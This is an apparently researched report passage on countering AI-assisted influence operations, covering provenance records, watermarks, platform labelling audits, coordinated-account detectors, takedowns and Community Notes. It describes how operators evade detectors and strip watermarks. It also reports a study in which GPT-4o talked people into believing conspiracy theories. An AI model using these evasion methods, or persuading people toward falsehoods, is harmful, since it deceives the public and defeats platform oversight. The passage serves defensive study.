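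Even a small drop in acceptance of true items matters because most of what people read is true. In an Indian field experiment described on a World Bank blog, training reduced the share of false items that people accepted by 11 percentage points and the share of true items by four. If 2% of the items in someone's feed were false, the trained person would accept about two fewer false items and 39 fewer true ones out of every 1,000. The training would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if more than about 27% of the items were false.

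At 2%, the training would still be worthwhile if believing a false item did at least 18 times as much harm as doubting a true one. That ratio is plausible for a forged announcement that a city's water is about to be cut off, but not for most posts that influence operations produce.

The right amount of doubt also depends on how sceptical people already are. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and were somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Many people therefore already have the skill a course would teach, and may need instruction less than a reason to use that skill. The pupils in Bihar, by contrast, tended to trust almost everything. Their belief in true health stories dipped slightly after the course, but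 the dip was no longer detectable four months later.

Teaching doesn't always make people more doubtful of true news. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* describes a Hungarian intervention built around people's role as an expert in their own family. Four weeks later, participants believed false political news less (*d* = 0.27) and true news just as much. In contrast, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that tips made Americans more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

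### Learning to spot AI-made images

Some newer lessons teach people to recognise AI-made content. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compares general tips about misinformation with detailed tips on detecting AI-generated images. The detailed tips did more to help people tell true headlines from false ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports a trial of five short lessons with 1,200 Americans. The lessons included a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI generates fake images. They improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing trust in real images.

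Training can help professionals too. *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (Mann, 2026) describes a 30-minute session for 32 American intelligence analysts, who were initially no better than the general public at telling AI-generated images from real ones. An expert showed them telltale patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because of a 14-point improvement on real images. With so few people, the true overall gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Still, the result shows that this kind of training doesn't have to make people more likely to mistake real images for fakes.

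There is no good evidence that these gains hold up against newer image generators. The analysts were trained in 2024, and a lesson about misshapen hands is useless once a generator draws hands correctly. The Nation (2026) reports that the best AI images no longer reliably contain extra or mismatched limbs. In a March 2026 test, most young people could identify AI images only about half the time. People who learned the old signs may mistake an image without them for a genuine one, a risk that advice to look for clumsy grammar also carries.

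Practice with feedback may be easier to keep up to date. In an experiment with manipulated social media images, telling people whether each of their guesses was right helped them about as much as adding educational material. A school or platform could replace the practice images whenever a new generator came out, without first working out how to recognize that generator's images. But someone would have to keep replacing the images, and people would have to keep returning to practice.

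The trials above concern images, and AI-written text has even fewer signs to look for. An operator can remove a model's known habit with one instruction, as No Bell's operator did with long dashes. Readers would also learn little from knowing that a text came from a chatbot, since honest people use chatbots to write too.

Checking the source avoids most of these problems. A voter who sees a video of a minister taking a bribe can ask who posted it first and whether any newspaper has confirmed it. Those questions remain useful however good AI generators become, and they also help with a genuine video that has a false caption, which contains no AI artefacts. If a file carries a signed record of its origin, the check may take only seconds. Checking is least useful in the first hours of a war or disaster, when nobody has had time to confirm anything.

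## Provenance records, watermarks and AI labels

A reliable record of a picture's origin, carried in the file, can save readers a lot of searching. Provenance records and watermarks can supply that record automatically, and platforms can use them to display AI labels. These marks work fairly well for images and video from the big AI companies but badly for short posts, which make up much of what fake accounts publish. In audits from 2025 and 2026, platforms failed to label much of the AI-generated media that testers uploaded. Even when people notice and believe a label, the message may persuade them just as much.

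### How C2PA records a file's history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main open standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a dam on the disputed river with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera notes facts about the picture, such as when and with what device the photographer took it. C2PA calls these notes assertions.
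2. The camera runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one pixel produces a different string. The camera adds this hash to the record, which ties the record to that exact picture.
3. The camera gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera stores in the file.
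4. Back at the office, an editor crops the picture. The editing program adds a new manifest when it exports the result. C2PA recommends doing this only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and every extra manifest makes checking harder.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature and shows who signed.

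A digital certificate links each key to a named signer. C2PA (2025) chose a type of certificate that websites already use to prove their identity, to make the standard easy for companies to adopt. Software can still check a signature years later if it comes with a trusted time stamp.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in a record depends on the signer's identity. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the picture is what it appears to be. Someone could photograph a screen displaying an AI-generated image, and the camera would sign the result as a real photograph. If the River Policy Institute got a certificate, it could sign its own reports. Readers would then know that a report came from the institute, but not who was paying for it.

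AI companies use the same standard to declare that their tools made something. Claude, for example, attaches a signed note to image files it produces, recording that it made or processed them.

### What a screenshot removes

The manifest travels with the file but isn't part of the picture, so a screenshot copies the picture without the manifest. Saving the picture in another format can also remove the manifest, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Platforms often compress uploads and may discard the manifest in the process. If the manifest survives but the image data has changed, the hash no longer matches and the check fails, even though the picture may look identical.

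People can therefore infer very little from a missing record. The picture may come from an old phone, a platform may have stripped the data, or a propagandist may have removed it.

The standard includes a way to recover a lost record. According to imgkey, a website about Content Credentials, a publisher can store the record in an online registry and link it to the picture through a watermark or a fingerprint. The fingerprint summarises what the picture looks like, so compression hardly affects it. Software can calculate the fingerprint of a copy that has lost its record and use it to look up the original. This helps only if the publisher registered the picture and the platform or reader runs the search.

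### Watermarks as a second layer

A watermark slightly changes the content itself, so it can survive some of the handling that removes a manifest. A manifest can hold a detailed history, so the two complement each other. Simons (2026) notes in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Google and OpenAI both watermark AI-generated images with SynthID, a Google DeepMind system.

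SynthID also has a text version, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic adopted a variant for Claude in 2026. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and often several choices would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". The watermark makes this choice using a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of the random number normally used. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it more often than they would by chance.

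A text watermark works only where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it. Proofread text also carries little of the watermark, because nearly all the words are the user's own. A translation carries the full watermark, since the model chooses every word. Watermarking is therefore useful against operators who write in their own language and publish in another, but much less useful against Bogus Bylines, whose operators had ChatGPT polish their articles.

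### Why short text is hard to mark

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could be swapped for a similar one. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four that match by chance in the ordinary version.

Seven out of eight sounds convincing, but chance can produce it fairly often. Suppose each swappable word in unmarked text has a 50% chance of matching, independently of the others. The probability of at least *k* matches among *n* words is then

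P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. For seven out of eight, this is 9/256, or 3.5%. The table extends the example to longer texts with about the same proportion of swappable words and matches.

| Length of text | Swappable words | Words that match the key | Probability that unmarked text does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 words | 8 | 7 | 1 in 28 |
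| 150 words | 22 | 19 | About 1 in 2,300 |
| 550 words | 80 | 70 | About 1 in 600 billion |

A platform that scanned a million human-written posts of 55 words would wrongly flag about 35,000 of them. It could flag only posts with a perfect score, but then it would miss many watermarked posts. The real numbers will differ, since Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings, but any watermark of this kind needs enough words to be detected reliably.

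Investigators could partly get around this by checking an account's posts together. Ten 55-word posts contain as many swappable words as one 550-word article. The same method would suit a network of fake news sites, such as the French advertising agency's. But the watermark contains no information about the user, so it can't show that two sites share an operator.

Operators can also remove a text watermark. Anthropic expects one to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and an operator could do the rewriting with a model that doesn't watermark its output.

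Each company's key finds only that company's watermark, so a newspaper would need a separate detector for every major model. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that it had looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found six and fooled all but one. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to approved organisations, including news media and fact-checkers. Opening it to everyone would help ordinary readers, but would also let influence operators test whether they had edited a text enough to evade detection.

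### How often platforms label AI media

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that only one of eight platforms told users that a marked AI video wasn't real. That platform was YouTube, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*, and the notice was easy to miss.

In October 2025, Indicator ran a much larger test than the single-video one, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%).

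Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content.

The results of the March audit depended heavily on which tool had made the content. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI. This suggests that platforms could label much more with existing technology if they and AI companies made their systems work together.

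In these audits, Indicator checked whether the platforms' ordinary labelling worked. The platforms would probably do worse against a propagandist, who has a reason to avoid a label by taking a screenshot first or using a tool that adds no mark.

Patchy labelling also makes a missing label hard to interpret. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of them and no real images. Of the 933 unlabelled images, 133, or about 14%, are still AI-generated. An unlabelled image therefore has about an 86% chance of being real, only a little higher than the 80% chance for any image before labelling. If the platform labelled 67% of the AI-generated images, about 8% of unlabelled images would be AI-generated.

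### What labels do to readers

People may treat an unlabelled item as checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when only some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, readers rated the false headlines without one as more accurate. AI labels could have a similar effect, which would benefit operators who strip the marks from their files.

When an item does carry a label, the main question is whether the label makes the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

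The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on this shift, on how accurate participants thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so participants hadn't simply overlooked the labels.

PsyPost notes some limits to this result. The data date from 2024, all participants were American, and the messages were factual and logical, which may have protected them from the distrust people often feel towards AI. A label might reduce the persuasiveness of an emotional post more. Still, the result is consistent with the 2025 voter experiments, in which chatbots persuaded people who knew they were talking to an AI.

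Labels can also affect the wrong content. The Debrief describes an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The researchers had not expected the second effect, so other teams should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that result. A more basic reason to expect labels to misfire is that they describe how something was made, not whether it is true. An honest charity might have to label a leaflet because it used a chatbot to translate it, while a lie typed by a person would need no label.

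Some experts expect labels to affect engagement more than persuasion. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If so, labels might reduce an operation's reach even without making its messages less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect on people's intention to share, but they tested written policy arguments, and people may react differently when they learn that what they took for a photograph was made by AI.

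### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make it easier to deny things that really happened. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and some voters will believe the denial because they know deepfakes exist. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake, in five experiments published in 2024 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals from text or video. Some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake.

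The false denials worked for scandals reported in text. In one experiment, which the researchers describe for Brookings, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the denial. The denials swayed even supporters of the opposing party. For scandals shown on video, the denials mostly had no detectable effect. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gain from the denial.

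Video may no longer offer the same protection. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that calling genuine audiovisual evidence fake can work. People may have become more willing to doubt video as AI-generated video has improved, though differences between the experiments could also explain the change.

This matters for influence operations because states need to deny things as well as spread stories. If a journalist published a genuine recording of the neighbouring country's minister hiring the marketing firm, the minister could say that AI had made it. A public that had heard constant warnings about deepfakes might well believe the minister. Detecting fakes is of little use here, because the absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a recording is real. A signed record from the recording device would be much better evidence.

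### The law in December 2026

The European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The table shows the main duties.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-made | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
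| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI to produce published content | Label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check them | 2 August 2026, with major changes on 30 September |
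| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and disclose it to users | 1 January 2027 |

The December date is new. The EU gave systems already on the market before 2 August extra time to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this grace period has expired. A company that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

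The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can comply. For images, audio, video and documents, it generally asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code exempts very short text but requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking would harm the quality only of texts shorter than this.

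The threshold leaves out most social media posts. The code would not have required a watermark on any of the tweets that Fish Food's operator requested, but it would require one on long articles like those of Bogus Bylines.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU, and must show in some other way that their marking is good enough.

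The duty to label published text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it has a large exception. Barnes & Thornburg explains that the duty lapses if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checked and printed a Bogus Bylines article would probably not have to label it. The exception makes sense for honest newspapers, which shouldn't need a warning on every article that a journalist drafted with a chatbot. But it makes the most successful AI-assisted articles, those that get past an editor, the least likely to carry a label.

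California's act doesn't cover text. Weeks after the act took effect, the state rewrote it through SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the act now covers public AI systems of any size, rather than only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must still embed a hidden disclosure that is extremely difficult to remove and contains the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

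The platform duty that starts in January could matter more, since the audits found that platforms often ignore existing marks. It applies to social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. The EU's marking rules place no equivalent direct duty on platforms. TechInformed reports that sites hosting AI models for download also face new duties in 2027, and that makers of recording devices follow in 2028. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

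### How well the marks fit influence operations

Marks work best when the people sharing AI-generated content aren't trying to hide its origin. Many of those who shared AI-generated videos during the war between Israel and Iran probably had no reason to remove a mark. If the platforms had read the marks and labelled the clips within minutes, millions of viewers would at least have known that they weren't watching real missile strikes. Even some propagandists don't hide their use of AI. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, included labelled cartoons.

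Covert operators who want to hide their use of AI can easily write short posts, take screenshots, or run an open-weight model that adds no watermark. Mistral has signed the EU code, but it can't stop people who download its models from switching off the watermark. A legal duty to label published content will not deter an intelligence service. It could be more effective against a commercial firm inside the EU, which regulators can identify and fine.

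Other operations depend little on AI content. Dark Clark's unwitting researchers wrote real papers, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged any of them. An editor would also have learned little from a positive result on a Bogus Bylines pitch, since honest freelancers use chatbots too.

Signing genuine material looks more promising, because it relies on honest people, not propagandists, to cooperate. A news agency can sign its war photographs, and a ministry can sign its announcements. C2PA's stated purposes for its standard include journalism and the use of important footage as evidence. If Lima's education authority had signed all its official documents, and schools had known to check, the forged instructions to hold events about Ukraine would have stood out as unsigned. The authority would not have needed to know who forged them or whether AI had helped.

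Signing works best for institutions that publish regularly, since people can learn to expect their signature. It does much less for a bystander with an old phone or an official who leaks a recording and can't risk leaving device details in the file, because their evidence will often be unsigned. As signed footage becomes more common, a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording will be able to point to the missing signature.

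## Platform removals, corrections and public exposure

Once an operation's posts are online, platforms can delete the accounts, fact-checkers and ordinary users can correct the claims, and investigators can name the people behind the operation. Platforms still catch operations that use AI, because they look mainly at how accounts behave, but many fake accounts survive for weeks. Corrections work on people who see them but often arrive after most of the sharing is over. Naming an operation can warn editors about a front that no platform controls, but it can also give a failing operation more attention than it had attracted on its own.

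### How platforms find coordinated accounts

A firm using forty accounts to influence opinion on a river treaty can have a chatbot word every post differently, but it still has to open the accounts, log in from somewhere, and have the accounts promote each other. Platforms look for the traces this activity leaves, many of which outsiders can't see.

Every covert network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. Meta found the networks through their behaviour, technical indicators and the links between accounts. It caught one Iranian network even though the network used proxy addresses and clean devices to hide what its accounts had in common. The report provides good evidence that using AI doesn't make an operation undetectable. It provides little information about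 how many operations escape detection, since it can only describe the networks Meta found.

Researchers outside the platforms have to work from public posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well that works when AI writes the campaign. The researchers collected about a million messages from 195 real Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's story.

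Their detectors compare channels in pairs and calculate how strongly each pair is tied:

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts each channel wrote. Two fake farmers with 50 posts each and 20 matches score 0.4, while two news agencies with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches score only 0.05. Without this correction, the detectors ranked large news channels as more suspicious than the campaign, because outlets that cover the same war inevitably publish similar posts.

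The detector determines what counts as a match. The table gives each detector's area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What counts as a match | Campaign it catches | Score | How the operator avoids it | Score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the same post | 1.00 | AI rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
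| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About chance |
| Similar meaning, in any language | Each channel pushes the story four times a day | 1.00 | Each channel pushes a vaguer story once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors fail against changes that an operator can make with a chatbot and almost no effort. Comparing meaning is much harder to evade, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

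The detector struggled with quiet campaigns. Despite a score of 0.87, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. When its threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the quietest campaign's channels, it also flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the rates are uncertain, but a platform that acted on such a detector alone would silence some political communities far more often than others.

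Tests of this kind can also overstate how well a detector works. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen users, although bots are harder to distinguish from real people who post just as often.

### What coordinated agents may change

Operators already seem to be moving towards less conspicuous methods. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and concluded that they were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and imitated the language of real communities.

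AI agents would make this cheaper, since staff would not have to manage each account. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen criminals or propagandists use such agents extensively, but it had seen partial automation. An Israeli firm for hire connected its fake accounts to an AI company's service, which wrote comments to fit each post. The comments made the firm's main accounts look popular, in a scheme its staff called "Mother-Child". Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. About 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

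Influence operations run by AI agents still need accounts, phone numbers and internet connections, so a platform's private data should stay useful for detection longer than anything visible in public posts. This gives large platforms an advantage over outside researchers, and services that do little moderation, such as Telegram, are especially exposed.

Ordinary users' reliance on AI could make coordinated campaigns even harder to detect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents ran all the channels, including the innocent ones. Those channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, and every detector failed. Some innocent channels also picked up the campaign's story and repeated it, which made them look like members of the campaign. Real people who use chatbots probably won't become that uniform, but a coordinated group stands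 out less as honest posts become more alike.

### How many fake accounts survive

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, regularly buys fake engagement and counts how much of it the platforms remove. In its latest test, it bought likes, comments, shares and views in the autumn of 2025 and identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered them (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*).

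| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The centre's published table and text disagree about TikTok's engagement.)

The average removal rate was 50.4%, compared with 13% in 2024. That is a large improvement, but the average gives every platform equal weight, and without the Russian network VKontakte it would be about 43%. Deleting an account also doesn't necessarily remove its activity. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

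The accounts in this test were cheap bots that inflated the numbers on harmless posts, so the results don't show how long a carefully managed persona would last. Platforms appear to do much better against an operation they already know about. Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media* reports a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, from the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the posts that the institute traced to Matryoshka, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. The NATO centre saw the same contrast within TikTok, which cleaned up the posts that researchers reported and left similar activity on posts they didn't report, so outside investigators matter even to companies with large security teams.

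Replacing a lost account costs little. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an index of what vendors charge to pass the text-message check most platforms require for a new account. The average price was $0.26 for a phone number in the United States, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. Verifying forty accounts would cost the river-treaty firm about $10 at the American price and almost $200 at the Japanese price.

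Higher prices would matter most on Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account from the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because operators were buying them. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a voter in another.

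### Takedowns and the operators who return

Years of removals have limited the reach of Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent covert campaign, but have not ended it. The operation still tries to run large numbers of crude political advertisements, and Meta's systems usually block them before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They returned in March, now targeting Hungary ahead of its election.

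The organisations behind Doppelganger had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns. One promoted a party in Armenia's June election and had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram when Meta removed it. Another invented a research institute in Moldova that ran opinion polls with leading questions, then advertised the answers as statistics. Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of these efforts. Meta has stopped Doppelganger's mass advertising from reaching people, but several small, varied campaigns may be harder to find than a single repetitive one.

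How early a platform acts matters more than how many accounts it deletes. Meta says it removed an operation in Poland and Belarus in late 2025 before the operation had built a real audience. It caught another network, run from France and Spain and probably for Russian clients, much later in its growth. That network had only 38 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages, but its pages had about 184,200 followers. The operators had spent around $21,400 on advertisements, using patriotic but nonpolitical ones to attract real people without triggering the rules on political advertising. They then posted anti-Ukrainian and pro-Russian material to this audience. Deleting the pages prevented further posts, but followers had already seen this material.

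Operators can prepare for removals by stockpiling accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for sale once they were old enough to look trustworthy. Meta described them in connection with fraud, but influence operations buy from the same kind of supplier. A dormant account has no posts for a text detector to analyze, so a platform can identify it only by how it was created.

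### Fact-checks

People who read a fact-check usually believe the false claim less. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, cite surveys in which half of American adults and 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. Warning labels from fact-checkers still have some effect on people who distrust them. Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, and found that labels reduced belief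 in false headlines by 27.6% overall and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

A fact-checker can examine only a few claims a day, and few people visit fact-checking websites. Partnerships with large platforms were therefore valuable, because a platform could attach one verdict to every copy of a claim. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnership in the United States, did so that April, and replaced it with notes written by users. Meta reports that independent fact-checkers in the EU still rate posts as false, altered or missing context, and it bans advertisements there that contain such content.

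### Community Notes

Meta's replacement follows the model of Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful, which makes it hard for one political side to push a note through alone.

People share a post much less once a community note appears on it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that didn't. The notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%. Chuai and colleagues covered a longer period and found a reduction of 62.0%. The two teams used different methods, but notes may also have become more effective, since Chuai and colleagues' estimate rose from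 about 25% in the programme's first months to 70% after 21 months.

Notes do far less to a post's total spread, because most of the sharing is over by the time they appear. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues found only 11.6% fewer reposts and 5.5% fewer views. The total effect is roughly

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note appears

so their figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come (0.116 / 0.461 ≈ 0.25).

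Chuai and colleagues measured a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appeared, while the average post got half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. If sharing kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 13% of the reposts would still be to come after 18.1 hours, and a 62% reduction in those would cut the total by 8%. A note that appeared after 6.25 hours would cut it by 31%. Real posts don't fade so regularly, but the comparison illustrates how much the delay reduces a note's effect.

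Other studies found similar delays. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours before the first helpful note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that notes on health posts took 10.4 hours to be written and another 7.2 hours to get a verdict from raters. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

Notes also have less effect on posts from accounts with more followers, where an influence operation's most successful posts tend to appear. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a note reduced reposts by 56% for these accounts and by 69% for accounts with fewer followers. And volunteers have nothing to correct when a front organisation publishes an accurate article.

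### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025, although people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86% a year later. Their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that readers saw in June 2026. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that displayed one, which suggests that AI is covering posts volunteers would have missed.

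It is less clear whether AI makes notes appear sooner. When the company's AI and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer. That AI's successful notes took a median of 7.38 hours to be accepted, compared with 5.90 hours for notes by people, a difference just short of statistical significance. Raters judged 1.12% of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the notes by people.

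Community Notes on X now has too few raters. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, found that X users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. They propose reusing accepted notes. Of 340 claims that had received notes on X, they found 140 on Bluesky as well. Almost half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note existed, so their readers could have seen a correction immediately.

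An automatic system for matching notes to posts costs about $151 per million posts. When people checked its matches, only 72.6% of the notes fitted the post. Readers would soon learn to ignore corrections if more than a quarter of the flagged posts carried the wrong one, so the system needs either a much better filter or a person to approve each match. It could still help against an operation that plants the same claim on several platforms at once.

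### Corrective conversations with AI

A chatbot can answer the particular reasons someone gives for a false belief, which a short note can't do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's theory over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

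The result is impressive because people who believe conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence. The effect also lasted much longer than the persuasive effects in the large British experiment, most of which had faded after a month.

However, the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at spreading false beliefs. An honest chatbot therefore has some advantage, but a propagandist has no reason to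 give that instruction.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot at all is the harder problem, as Chen and colleagues' advertisement showed. Conversations that people start themselves look more promising. Users of X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true, and X uses those questions to decide which posts its AI note writers should see. But people who ask are already doubtful, and the voters most likely to believe an operation's story may never ask.

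### What naming an operation achieves

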